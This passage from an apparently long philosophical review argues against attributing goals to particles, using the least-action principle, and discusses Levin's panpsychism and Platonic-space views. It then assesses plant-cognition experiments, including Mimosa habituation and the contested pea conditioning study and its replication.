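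Even the claim that every living thing has a mind is ambiguous, because writers use "mind" both for cognition and for sentience, as Oest points out in *Life–Mind Continuity*. The philosopher Evan Thompson, for example, attributed cognition to all living things because they make sense of their surroundings, but at first he thought sentience came later in evolution, with nervous systems. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, looks for the basis of subjective experience in cognitive processes that depend on metabolism. Electrons have no metabolism, so he has a reason not to attribute experience to them.

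In their 2020 essay, Levin and Dennett made a claim about the goals of "unthinking" agents, not about experience. *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a commentary on the essay, notes that they were careful not to call such simple systems conscious.

In an interview that Levin and Dennett gave to the writer Melanie Challenger, Dennett called every living thing a "cognizer", even athlete's foot. But he said that stones can't make mistakes, whereas many very simple mechanisms can. He thinks a system that can make a mistake must be using information, and he recommends tricking a system to learn how it works. We can deflect an electron with a magnet, but we can't trick it into taking the wrong path, so by this test electrons can't make mistakes either.

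Levin told Thought Economics that cognition may have come before life. But his work doesn't fit neatly into the usual form of panpsychism. *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* (2025) distinguishes people who think consciousness is a basic feature of nature from those who think it is explained by physical and functional facts but is far more common than most people assume. The article places Levin and his colleague Nicolas Rouleau in the second, naturalistic group because they argue that many popular theories of consciousness imply that fairly simple systems have it.

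### What a ball seems to want

The case for goals in particles depends on the principle of least action. Let *K* be an object's energy of motion and *V* its potential energy, which for a ball depends on its height. The action is the difference between them, added up over the whole trip:

*S* = ∫ (*K* − *V*) d*t*

Suppose somebody throws a 1-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height 2 seconds later. If gravity accelerates it at 10 metres per second squared, it rises 5 metres. We can compare this flight with imaginary flights of the same general shape that take the same time but peak at some other height, *h* metres:

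*S*(*h*) = (4/3)(*h*<sup>2</sup> − 10*h*)

The real flight, which peaks at 5 metres, has the lowest action, about −33.3 joule-seconds, compared with −32 for a peak of either 4 or 6 metres. It looks as though the ball has compared all the possible flights and picked the one with the lowest action.

But a ball that responds only to the force on it at each moment would take exactly the same path. To see why, add a small change η to the path, leaving its two ends where they were. If *m* is the ball's mass, *a* its acceleration and *x* its height, the action changes by

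δ*S* = −∫ (*ma* + d*V*/d*x*) η d*t*

plus terms that are negligible when the change is small enough. For this to be zero whatever small change we try, the part in brackets must be zero at every moment:

*ma* = −d*V*/d*x*

This is Newton's law that mass times acceleration equals force. Conversely, any object that obeys Newton's law from moment to moment satisfies the action principle, without needing to compare paths or register where it is going.

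The goal description therefore predicts nothing extra. In one way it is worse, because a goal is supposed to help an observer predict where a system will end up, but this calculation requires the observer to already know where and when the ball lands. If somebody hits the ball with a bat halfway up, it follows a new path to somewhere else instead of correcting its course to reach the catcher. That path also satisfies the action principle, so the ball's goal would have to be wherever it happens to go.

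The name of the principle is also misleading, since the action isn't always the least possible. Take a 1-kilogram weight hanging at rest on a spring that would make it bob once every 2 seconds. If we measure its energy from the resting position, the action for staying still is zero. Now imagine that the weight moves *A* metres away and smoothly back over 1.5 seconds. For a path shaped like half a sine wave, the action is

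*S* ≈ −2.06*A*<sup>2</sup>

This is negative and keeps falling as *A* grows, so no path over 1.5 seconds has the least action. If the weight had the goal of minimising its action, it would be failing badly by staying where it is.

The principle actually requires the action to be stationary, which means that very small changes to the path barely change the action. Ground is level in this sense at the bottom of a valley, at the top of a hill and in the middle of a mountain pass, so meeting this requirement is not the same as seeking the least action.

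Quantum mechanics doesn't support attributing a goal to the particle. In Feynman's version, every possible path contributes equally to the probability that a particle will arrive somewhere. The contributions from paths near the stationary one reinforce one another, while most of the rest cancel out. For a large object like a ball, this leaves the ordinary path, though nothing chose it. Levin also mentions that particles behave indeterminately, but random behavior isn't directed toward a goal. Supposing that a radioactive atom wants to decay doesn't help anyone predict when it will.

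A defender could reply that physicists find the action principle very useful. The motion of a double pendulum is often easier to work out from the action than from a list of forces, and Levin's measure of efficiency counts saved effort. But the mathematics saves the effort, and the calculation is the same if nobody mentions a goal. The goal also doesn't help an observer control the pendulum, because the pendulum has no stored target to reset.

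By the usefulness criterion, then, a particle scores zero, as a thermos does. The missile was harder to judge because, unlike an electron, it corrects its course toward something, so it was unclear whether to describe that correction as a goal.

### Does a continuum need a zero?

If the usefulness criterion gives particles a score of zero, the slide must rely on a second criterion for goals. This seems to be that anything physicists can describe as optimising a quantity has a goal. That criterion is far broader, and it comes close to the idea behind Shah's recipe, under which every rock has a perfectly satisfied goal.

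The absence of a sharp line between agents and non-agents doesn't imply that agency has no lower bound, because a continuous scale can include zero. For example, Latin changed gradually into Italian, but Cicero spoke no Italian.

Some scales lack an attainable zero. Nobody can cool an object to absolute zero, for instance, but physicists have a separate reason, from thermodynamics, for believing this. Levin's separate reason for thinking that consciousness may have no zero is that particles have goals, and he loses that reason if they don't.

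On a continuum account based on usefulness, many systems have zero agency, including the thermos. In Fridman's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, a podcast interview, Levin describes physics as our name for systems that at least seem to suit very simple, "low-agency" models. But if the best model of a system includes no goals, the system has zero agency by this criterion, rather than low agency.

Levin could answer that we haven't found the right goal model yet. In a comment on a philosopher's blog, he writes that people have to work very hard to notice agency in minimal systems such as simple chemical reactions. This is a fair warning about chemistry, where a network of reactions might learn in ways nobody has tested. It is much less convincing for an electron, because physicists can already predict the strength of its magnetism to about one part in a trillion, which leaves very little for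 a goal model to improve.

The supposed goals of particles also do nothing to explain the goals of larger things. If somebody crushes a thermostat, all its particles are still there, but it no longer regulates the room's temperature. This example fits Levin's view that organisation matters more than accumulation. That view also suggests that a continuum account could start with simple feedback loops and leave particles out.

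### Is consciousness tied to goals?

Even if a particle had a goal, it would be conscious only if consciousness accompanied the pursuit of goals, and Dennett gives a reason to doubt that it always does. When he picked blueberries while carrying on a conversation, his hands found the ripe ones, and he compared the experience to watching somebody else's hands.

Levin answers such cases by suggesting that a human being is a patchwork of many consciousnesses, only one of which can usually talk. On this view, whatever controlled Dennett's hands might have had its own experience without being able to report it. This is possible, but if we can always posit unreported experience, no case of unconscious goal pursuit could count against the premise.

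Levin's *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* similarly argues that not feeling your liver being conscious proves nothing, since you don't feel Levin being conscious either. He is right, but other people can describe their experiences and have brains like yours, and you have neither kind of evidence for a liver.

In *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, Schleisman and Levin (2026) argue, mostly with examples of people, that consciousness doesn't depend on complicated thinking. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, yet her autobiography describes a rich inner life. A woman known as EG was born without a left temporal lobe, which normally handles much of language processing. She finished graduate school and learned Russian well enough to dream in it. People who are colour-blind have less varied sensations than others, but nobody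 thinks they are less conscious.

Behaviour can mislead too. Schleisman and Levin imagine aliens watching workers in an Amazon warehouse, where scanners worn on the wrist and fingers show each worker where to go and what to pick up. The aliens would see a narrow set of repetitive movements and might badly underestimate the workers. Similarly, a patient with locked-in syndrome may be fully conscious but almost completely paralysed.

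These are good reasons not to measure consciousness by the variety of someone's senses or actions. They are much weaker evidence that simple things are conscious, because everyone in the examples has a very complex brain. Unlike electrons, all these people also have a working brainstem, which monitors the state of the body. Schleisman and Levin themselves mention this and say that consciousness may depend on it.

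The argument also weakens the inference from goals to consciousness. If consciousness doesn't rise and fall with a system's cognitive abilities, a system's degree of agency would be a poor guide to its degree of consciousness, and a cell's or molecule's ability to steer toward a goal would be weaker evidence that it feels anything. Schleisman and Levin still think that consciousness may come in degrees and that a mature theory will have to consider systems simpler than a single cell.

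### Minds from outside the physical world

In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2025) proposes a much bolder view, that genes and environment don't fully account for what living things and machines can do. He starts from mathematics. Changing the laws of physics wouldn't change the number *e* (about 2.718), yet facts about such numbers seem to affect what happens in the physical world. He calls the realm of these facts Platonic space, and suggests that it also contains more active patterns, including minds. On this view, embryos, robots and computer programs are interfaces through which these patterns enter, or "ingress" into, the physical world.

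On this view, parents and engineers build something that a mind can work through, rather than creating the mind itself. Levin now writes that consciousness "goes all the way down", and describes it as the view from Platonic space into the physical world. He accepts that this is a form of dualism, the theory that mind and matter are fundamentally different. Closer To Truth's *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary that Levin verified in July 2026, states his position more cautiously, saying that cognition extends at least as far down as chemical networks and that consciousness probably does too.

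This argument that mind is everywhere doesn't depend on the premise about least action. It may not be panpsychism in the strict sense, since it attributes minds to non-physical patterns rather than to particles. Closer To Truth's *Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* nevertheless calls it "a kind of dualist and panpsychist proposal". It also asks how abstract objects could affect a body, since philosophers have traditionally thought that such objects can't cause anything.

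Levin answers with two definitions of causation. He prefers the one on which *A* causes *B* if *A* is the most insightful explanation of why *B* happened rather than something else. He admits that this depends on the observer. The definition resembles the usefulness criterion, applied to causes instead of agents. Many people will want to know whether the most insightful explanation is also true. The other definition is that *A* causes *B* if changing *A* would have changed *B*. Levin thinks that Platonic patterns meet this condition as well. But he chose mathematical truths as his model because nobody can change them, so it is hard to see how anyone could test this.

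We can also understand the mathematics less dramatically, as a limit on what physical things can do. A three-legged stool never wobbles on uneven ground, because any three points lie in a plane. The carpenter doesn't have to build this stability in, but geometry exerts no force on the stool. *Platonic Space as Cognitive Construct* (2025) makes a related proposal, treating form as a constraint on natural processes without positing a separate realm.

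Levin plans to measure how much more form and behaviour simple programs and synthetic organisms produce than their makers put in. Such measurements could be valuable, but finding a surplus wouldn't show that it came from outside the physical world, since the carpenter gets a surplus too.

The Platonic view therefore goes well beyond the engineering reading of TAME. In the second part of *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik still describe claims about cognition as hypotheses about the best way to interact with a system. A biologist can test such a hypothesis on a flatworm without deciding whether minds exist outside physics. Levin seems aware of how far he has gone, since in *Platonic Space* (2025) he calls his proposal about active patterns "even more radical" than the idea that minds extend down into material that existed before life.

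### The panpsychists' reply

Panpsychists don't consider any of this an objection. Showing that premises lead to panpsychism refutes those premises only if panpsychism is false, and panpsychists think it is true. The philosopher Roelofs complains that many attacks on the view repeat objections that another panpsychist, Philip Goff, has already answered.

The best-known argument for panpsychism doesn't depend on goals. Physics describes what matter does, but not what it is like in itself. An electron's charge, for example, is defined by how the electron attracts and repels other things. The only matter anyone knows from the inside is their own brain, which has experiences. Goff and others think the simplest guess is that the rest of matter has some kind of experience too, however faint.

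Correcting the physics of least action does not weaken this argument, but the argument does not support agency in particles either. An electron with a faint experience would follow the same equations as one without, so a goal model would still have no advantage over them. A panpsychist can therefore accept that an electron has some experience and an agency score of zero.

Some panpsychists want more than this. Segall (2025), in *Goals Go All the Way Down*, holds that aim and value are built into reality along with subjectivity, and that evolution couldn't have produced them. He doubts that meaning can arise from mere matter, however many loops it forms. He was responding to a conversation between Levin and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who thinks purpose comes from such loops. Deacon objects that theories like Segall's assume what they need to explain. He also asks who benefits when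 a process reaches its supposed goal. A bacterium that finds sugar stays alive, but nothing gets better or worse for an electron when it reaches the end of its path.

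## Plant cognition as a test case

Unlike an electron, a pea seedling has something to lose, because it will die if it never reaches the light. Botanists and philosophers have argued for twenty years about what else to attribute to plants. They have also run experiments, but a second laboratory failed to reproduce one of the most striking results. Plants are therefore a good test of whether evidence can settle this kind of dispute.

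### Plant neurobiology

In 2006, Eric Brenner and colleagues introduced a field they called plant neurobiology in *Trends in Plant Science*. According to Discover's *A String of Unusual Experiments Claim to Show Plants Can Think*, one of the main arguments for the name was that plant cells communicate through action potentials, the brief electrical pulses that also travel along nerves. Some people in the field compared the root tip to a brain and compared cells that pass along the growth hormone auxin to chains of neurons.

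Thirty-six scientists signed a letter of protest the following year. In *Plant neurobiology* (2007), Alpi, Amrhein and colleagues accepted that plants have action potentials and send signals over long distances, but said there was no evidence of neurons, synapses or a brain. They also thought the comparison with nerves explained nothing. Neurotransmitters don't travel from cell to cell over long distances, as auxin does, and the transport proteins botanists had already identified could account for auxin's speed.

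Alpi and colleagues judge a new concept by whether it leads to new kinds of experiment. Levin and Resnik apply much the same test to cognitive terms, but the two sides disagree about the result.

Brenner's group replied that the field had more to offer than its name, and the botanist Anthony Trewavas defended the neural language as a valuable metaphor. The field's society later dropped "neurobiology" from its name and became the Society for Plant Signaling and Behavior, as Taiz, Alkon and colleagues recount in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019).

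People on both sides often conflate the claims that plants send signals, learn, pursue goals and have experiences. Hardly anyone disputes that plants send signals. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a 2026 review, describes how, in thale cress, a wound releases glutamate and sets off waves of calcium that switch on defences in distant parts of the plant. The disagreement is about whether to call this cognition or "sophisticated but non-mental physiology". By the usefulness criterion, the cognitive description would have to predict something about the waves or the defences that the chemistry doesn't, and nobody seems to have proposed such a prediction for this example.

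### Dropping a plant sixty times

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves within seconds when disturbed, apparently to deter animals that might eat them. But closed leaves can reduce the plant's photosynthesis by up to 40 per cent. Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, tested whether Mimosa would stop reacting to a harmless fall by folding its leaves.

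The experimenters put 56 potted plants in dim or bright light and let each pot slide 15 centimetres down a rail onto foam. Each plant went through seven sets of 60 drops in one day. At first all the leaves closed, but they began to reopen after four to six drops, and by the end of the training they had stopped closing. Such a decline in response is called habituation if it isn't due to fatigue or sensory adaptation, and many researchers consider it the simplest form of learning.

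Fatigue would mean that the leaves could no longer move, and sensory adaptation would mean that the plant had become less sensitive to the fall. To test for both, Gagliano and colleagues shook the trained plants for five seconds, and the leaves closed again. Ten minutes later the researchers resumed dropping the plants, and the leaves were open at the end of that set of drops.

Shaking made the leaves close, which rules out complete fatigue. Adaptation is harder to exclude. In *Plants don't think, they grow* (2019), a press release, Taiz objects that shaking was a stronger stimulus than dropping, so a less sensitive plant might still have responded to it. Taiz and colleagues also cite Biegler, who wants further controls for both fatigue and adaptation. One useful control would reverse the order, shaking plants until they stop folding and then dropping them. If the weaker stimulus closed the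 leaves, reduced sensitivity could not explain why they had stopped responding to the stronger one.

An older experiment has the same weakness. According to *Learning in Plants*, Mimosa leaves that had stopped responding to drops of water still closed at the touch of a finger, but a finger may press harder than a drop. *Long-term root electrotropism reveals habituation and hysteresis* describes a better-controlled experiment. Roots in an electric field turn toward the negative electrode, but the response weakens after about three hours. When researchers reversed the field after 17 hours without changing its strength, the roots immediately turned again. This result rules out fatigue and a general loss of sensitivity, although sensors on only one side of the root might have adapted.

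Gagliano's best evidence against simple adaptation is that the effect lasted longer than a loss of sensitivity usually does. Six days later, plants in dim light responded to the drops as little as they had at the end of training, while in bright light the effect had declined by 23 per cent. But the researchers measured the leaves only at the end of a set of 60 drops, and they acknowledged that the plants might have habituated again during the set. They did notice that leaves that closed reopened after only two or three drops, which suggests that some effect of the first day's training remained.

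They also made predictions from what the plant stands to gain. Closing its leaves harms a plant more in dim light, so a plant there should learn to ignore the drops sooner, and it did. This only weakly supports the goal model, because a plant that is short of energy might also tire sooner.

Gagliano and colleagues then moved trained plants from bright light to dim and from dim to bright, and retested them after 28 days. As they expected, the plants moved to dim light ignored the drops more. They also expected the plants moved to bright light to ignore the drops less, but these plants didn't change. The researchers called this persistence astonishing and took it as evidence of long memory. They may be right, but the goal model had predicted that these plants would change. If memory explains the plants that stayed the same and the energy lost by closing explains the plants that changed, almost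 any result would have fitted the model.

There is therefore a fairly good case that Mimosa habituates, but a poor one that a goal model predicts this better than a mechanistic model does. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (2026) gives equations for how a slime mould gradually stops slowing down in response to quinine, a chemical that normally repels it. If similar equations worked for Mimosa, they would explain how it habituates without referring to goals, which would make them an alternative to Gagliano's account of costs and benefits.

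### Peas, fans and blue light

Pavlov's dogs learned that the sound of a metronome predicted food, which is more demanding than habituation. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) reported that peas can similarly learn that wind predicts light.

Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. In each training session, a fan on one arm blew for an hour before a blue light came on. The fan stopped half an hour later, and the light went off half an hour after that. Some seedlings always had the fan and light on the same arm, and others always had them on opposite arms. The seedlings had three sessions a day for three days, and the light changed arms from time to time.

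On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to reach the fork, 26 of them got the fan without the light. The researchers placed the fan so that a seedling that had learned the association would grow away from the arm where it had last received light. The other 19 seedlings, the controls, got neither fan nor light, and all of them grew toward where they had last received light. Of the tested seedlings, 17 grew toward where the fan had signalled light would be. In a second experiment with 83 seedlings, the effect appeared only when training took place during the plants' daytime.

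How impressive the 17 seedlings are depends on how seedlings that had learned nothing would have grown. Suppose they would have behaved like the controls. After 19 controls out of 19, the prequential code gives the next seedling a probability of 20/21 of growing toward the last light. Describing the 26 tested seedlings with this baseline takes

17 × log<sub>2</sub>(21) + 9 × log<sub>2</sub>(21/20) ≈ 75 bits

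A learning model that gives each seedling a probability of 17/26 of following the fan takes about 24 bits to describe the results, so it saves 51. But suppose the fan only disturbs the seedlings, so that they grow at random instead of towards the last light. That baseline takes 26 bits, so the learning model saves less than 2, which is fewer than it would take to state the model. With random growth, at least 17 of the 26 seedlings would follow the fan in about 8 per cent of experiments.

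The controls therefore matter as much as the trained plants, and Taiz and colleagues found the control results hard to believe. Shoots growing in the dark swing in circles and gradually straighten up in response to gravity, which should erase a bend from the day before. Taiz and colleagues suggest that some shoot tips had already entered an arm of the tube, whose wall then held them there. Gagliano's team had checked for this in a pilot experiment, and none of its ten seedlings had entered an arm before the day of the test.

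*Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel, 2020) repeated the experiment with more seedlings. The table compares the main groups, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the fan had no effect on the day of the test.

| | 2016 experiment | 2020 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and light on the same arm | 13 tested, 10 controls | 61 tested, 60 controls |
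| Fan and light on opposite arms | 13 tested, 9 controls | 42 tested, 40 controls |
| Controls that grew toward the last light | All | More than half, but far from all |
| Tested seedlings compared with controls | *p* = 0.0027 and 0.0017 | *p* = 0.335 and 0.387 |
| Who scored the seedlings | One of the two experimenters | An outsider who did not know the treatments |
| Variety of pea | Massey Gem | Green Arrow |

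Markel also tested whether a fan disturbs seedlings never trained with one, and found no significant effect on the direction of growth. But these seedlings had little tendency to follow the last light even without a fan, so there was little for it to disturb. About 40 per cent of all the seedlings grew too fast or too slowly to be included in the results.

In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) argued that Markel's protocol could not have detected learning. Pavlov needed dogs that reliably salivated at food, but Markel's seedlings did not reliably follow light. Gagliano and colleagues suspected that light had leaked between Markel's tubes, which stood closer together than their own.

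Markel answered in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020) that all the lights came on at the same time, so stray light reached a seedling only when a much stronger light was on in its own tube. The surprising result was the reliable response to an hour of light in the original experiment, because thale cress seedlings have barely begun to bend after an hour.

Gagliano's objection is reasonable, and it makes Markel's experiment a weak test of learning. But the experiment is a better test of the original controls, which made 17 seedlings out of 26 look impressive. The pea result has been neither confirmed nor refuted, and Markel also says that peas may turn out to learn.

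### Newer claims of learning

Other researchers have since reported learning in other plants. Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, examine a study that trained wild strawberries to expect rich soil in either sunny or shady patches. Those trained to expect it in sunny patches later put more growth there, as predicted, but did not send more shoots there. A chemical treatment meant to erase the training had the opposite of the predicted effect. Mallatt and colleagues criticize the researchers for treating these mixed results as a success.

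*Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* (2025) reports that after a single session pairing ultrasound with drought, one stimulus set off the same gene activity as the other, and concludes that this confirms Gagliano's work. The result supports the general idea that plants can form associations, but gene activity in tomatoes can't confirm Gagliano's finding about the direction in which peas grow. If the tomatoes did form an association, plants that get the same ultrasound and drought at unrelated times shouldn't respond in the same way.

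Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, repeatedly gave Mimosa plants two days with light followed by one without. The plants came to move more in the dark hours before light was due than in those before a day without light. A model in which the plants only react to light can't predict this, because the light hasn't come on yet, but a model in which they expect light can. The main goal-free alternative is an internal clock that has adjusted to a three-day rhythm. Vishton and Bartosh therefore changed the length of the days to find out whether the plants were following elapsed time or the number of times the light had come on. This is the right kind of experiment because the two models then predict different behavior.

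### A bean and a pole

Besides learning, a plant's movements might also be a sign of goals. Climbing beans sweep their shoot tips in wide loops as they grow, and a bean that finds a support can climb toward the light. In *The dynamics of plant nutation* (2020), Raja, Silva and colleagues, including the philosopher Paco Calvo, asked whether a nearby pole changes these loops.

Researchers filmed ten pairs of bean plants from above, taking a picture every minute. One plant in each pair had a pole 30 centimetres away, and the recording ended when that plant touched the pole. The researchers then calculated the sample entropy of the movements, which is lower when movement is more predictable, meaning that stretches that begin alike also continue alike.

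The pole lowered the score by 0.027, from about 0.50 at the start (*p* < 0.03). About ten hours of growth had a similar effect with or without a pole. The analysis allowed for differences between pairs but not between individual beans, so one unusually steady bean could supply six readings supporting an effect of the pole. The pole had no detectable effect on how smoothly the beans swung back and forth. Raja and colleagues also found that the pole made the movement more complex, but their follow-up test used only the periods and timescales where their graphs already showed a difference.

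Even if the pole does make the loops more regular, that doesn't show that the bean is reaching for it. If the bean has that goal, its tip should arrive sooner than it would by sweeping around blindly. Researchers could test this by timing how long the tips of beans without a pole take to pass over a marked spot 30 centimetres away, and comparing that with the time other beans take to reach a pole. Raja and colleagues did not report such a comparison. The pole might also change the light that reaches the bean, despite their even lighting, and the shoot could respond to that.

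*Flexible control of movement in plants*, a 2019 study, investigated whether climbing peas anticipate the support they are about to grasp. *Temporal dynamics of plant movement under task constraints* (2026) followed peas as they approached thin and thick poles, but included only plants that succeeded in clasping one. That selection makes sense for a study of how successful plants move, but it means the study can't show how often peas succeed or what they do after a miss. Recovering from a miss would be much better evidence of a goal.

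Beans are easier to judge when people try to control them. In *Autonomously shaping natural climbing plants* (2018), engineers used the plants' growth toward blue light to direct where they climbed. This saves bending the stems by hand, so a model in which the bean seeks light is useful by comparison. But the engineers needed only the rule that beans grow toward blue light, which is as short and useful as the goal model, so the two tie, as they do for the heat-seeking missile.

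Mallatt and colleagues accept that plants have goals under the biologist Ernst Mayr's definition, which counts behaviour as goal-directed if an evolved program leads it to an adaptive end. But they deny that plants act proactively, by which they mean finding a goal without a trail of stimuli to follow. Some spiders do this. In one experiment, each spider saw its prey from the top of a cylinder, then had to climb down, losing sight of the prey, and choose between two winding routes. The spiders usually took the correct route two to four times as often as the wrong one.

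No plant has done anything comparable, but some plant behaviour falls between reacting and planning. Mallow leaves, for example, turn toward the coming sunrise with no trail to follow. An internal clock may be all that guides them, which is less than a plan but still lets the plant prepare for a future event.

### From learning to feeling

Gagliano claims that plants have subjective experience as well as the ability to learn. In a passage that Taiz and colleagues quote, she argues that an organism must have feelings to form associations, so "plants too must evaluate their world subjectively". The success of a learning model can't establish that plants have such experience.

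In reply, Taiz and colleagues put the likelihood that plants are conscious at "effectively nil", citing a survey of animal brains by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt. Feinberg and Mallatt found the features they consider necessary for consciousness only in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as octopuses. But a survey of animals can't show that experience always requires a brain. Calvo has suggested that plants might have a more alien kind of experience, without neurons. The fact that nobody can rule this out is not evidence for it.

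The better argument comes from an experiment that Mallatt and colleagues describe, in which a rat's spinal cord had been cut off from its brain. A shock to the tail made the tail less responsive to heat. After researchers repeatedly gave the leg a mild shock just before shocking the tail, the leg shock alone had the same effect. The spinal cord had learned an association, and most scientists think that an isolated spinal cord feels nothing. If so, peas could learn as Gagliano claims and still have no experience. Levin could reply that the spinal cord might have an experience it can't report, but then learning in a pea would be no better evidence of feeling than learning in a spinal cord.

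Mallatt and colleagues also question the claim that the root contains a brain. In maize, growth pushes all the cells out of the zone where the brain is supposed to be about every 4.7 hours, which leaves little time to build a stable network. They add that plant action potentials travel at 0.04 to 0.6 metres per second, compared with 0.5 to 100 in animals, and probably evolved to control water, since they push salt out of the cells.

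Trewavas replied in *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* (2021). He conceded that plants have no obvious anatomical brain but insisted that they have a functional equivalent, and he proposed the meristems, the regions where plants grow, as the sites of consciousness. As evidence of a plant nervous system, he cited J. C. Bose's early recordings of electrical signals in the phloem, the tissue that carries sugar. These recordings show that signals travel through the plant, but Mallatt and colleagues had asked for evidence of the constant two-way signaling that combines information in animal brains, which they said nobody had found in plants.

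The argument now includes a dispute about history. *Plant intelligence dux* and *Matthew 7:3*, both from 2024, attack a critical article by Kingsland and Taiz. They disagree partly over what the botanist MacDougal meant in 1908 when he allowed Mimosa only "the most generalized form of consciousness", which no experiment on a plant will settle. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* (2025) proposes experiments that would record how plants respond to light, sound and glutamate. But passing the test would be evidence of consciousness only if the theory behind it is right about which patterns indicate consciousness. *Plant emotion revisited* (2026) credits plants with emotions that needn't be conscious, which makes it still less clear what observation would count against the claim.

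### Agents that may not learn

Threshold theorists who require self-maintenance can count plants as agents without settling most of this dispute. A pea growing toward light meets the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues even if it never learns anything. These theorists can also agree with Adams that plants don't think and with Taiz that plants don't feel.

Plants raise other problems for these accounts. Wild strawberries spread by runners that root and form new plants, so it isn't obvious whether the agent is one rooted plant or the whole connected group. The folding of mimosa leaves looks like a reflex, and Barandiaran and colleagues were unsure how to classify reflexes.

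Learning matters more for Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Gagliano's two groups of peas come close to this test. Growing toward the fan would have led one group to the light, and growing away from it would have led the other there. If most seedlings in each group did grow the right way, they had adapted to this difference, which a thermostat can't do, but if Markel's result is typical, they hadn't.

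### Whether such claims can be refuted

Gagliano's claim about peas avoids DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint that people can find a goal to fit any behaviour after the event, because it predicted which arm of a tube most trained seedlings would enter. Markel's seedlings could have entered that arm but mostly showed no sign of the training. If later experiments reproduce Markel's result, the learning model will lose its advantage and the pea's score will fall. The failed replication counts against crediting peas with this kind of learning, but it also shows that a liberal ascription can be specific enough to fail a test.

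After two experiments in one laboratory, Gagliano and colleagues concluded that associative learning is "an essential component of plant behaviour" and proposed that all organisms share the ability. Sceptics are right to call this premature. The usefulness criterion didn't prevent it, because the criterion requires researchers to compare models but sets no minimum for how much data they should collect first.

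Defenders can also make a claim impossible to refute after an experiment fails. Gagliano's group gave a specific reason for the failed replication, that Markel's seedlings did not follow light reliably, and another laboratory can check it. Chis-Ciure and Levin's remark that looking for intelligence is a test of the observer carries a greater risk of making the claim irrefutable. If every failed experiment shows only that the experimenter hasn't found the right way to train a pea plant, no result could lower the plant's agency score.

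Broad claims, such as that plants are intelligent, are in a worse position. Taiz and colleagues mention at least 70 definitions of intelligence, and accept that every organism is intelligent if the word only means receiving and processing information. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* (2022) describes a survey in which 64 per cent of respondents gave the same opinion on every example of plant behaviour. Only two respondents separated the examples the researchers considered intelligent from the rest. The researchers' sorting is open to dispute, but most respondents seem to have been judging plants in general rather than each behaviour.

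The claim about peas is narrow enough to test again. Markel hopes that Gagliano's team will help with the next attempt, which would use the same supplier of peas and the same lights and fans. If the controls all grew toward the last light and the trained seedlings did too, the result could not be due to peas that don't respond to light.
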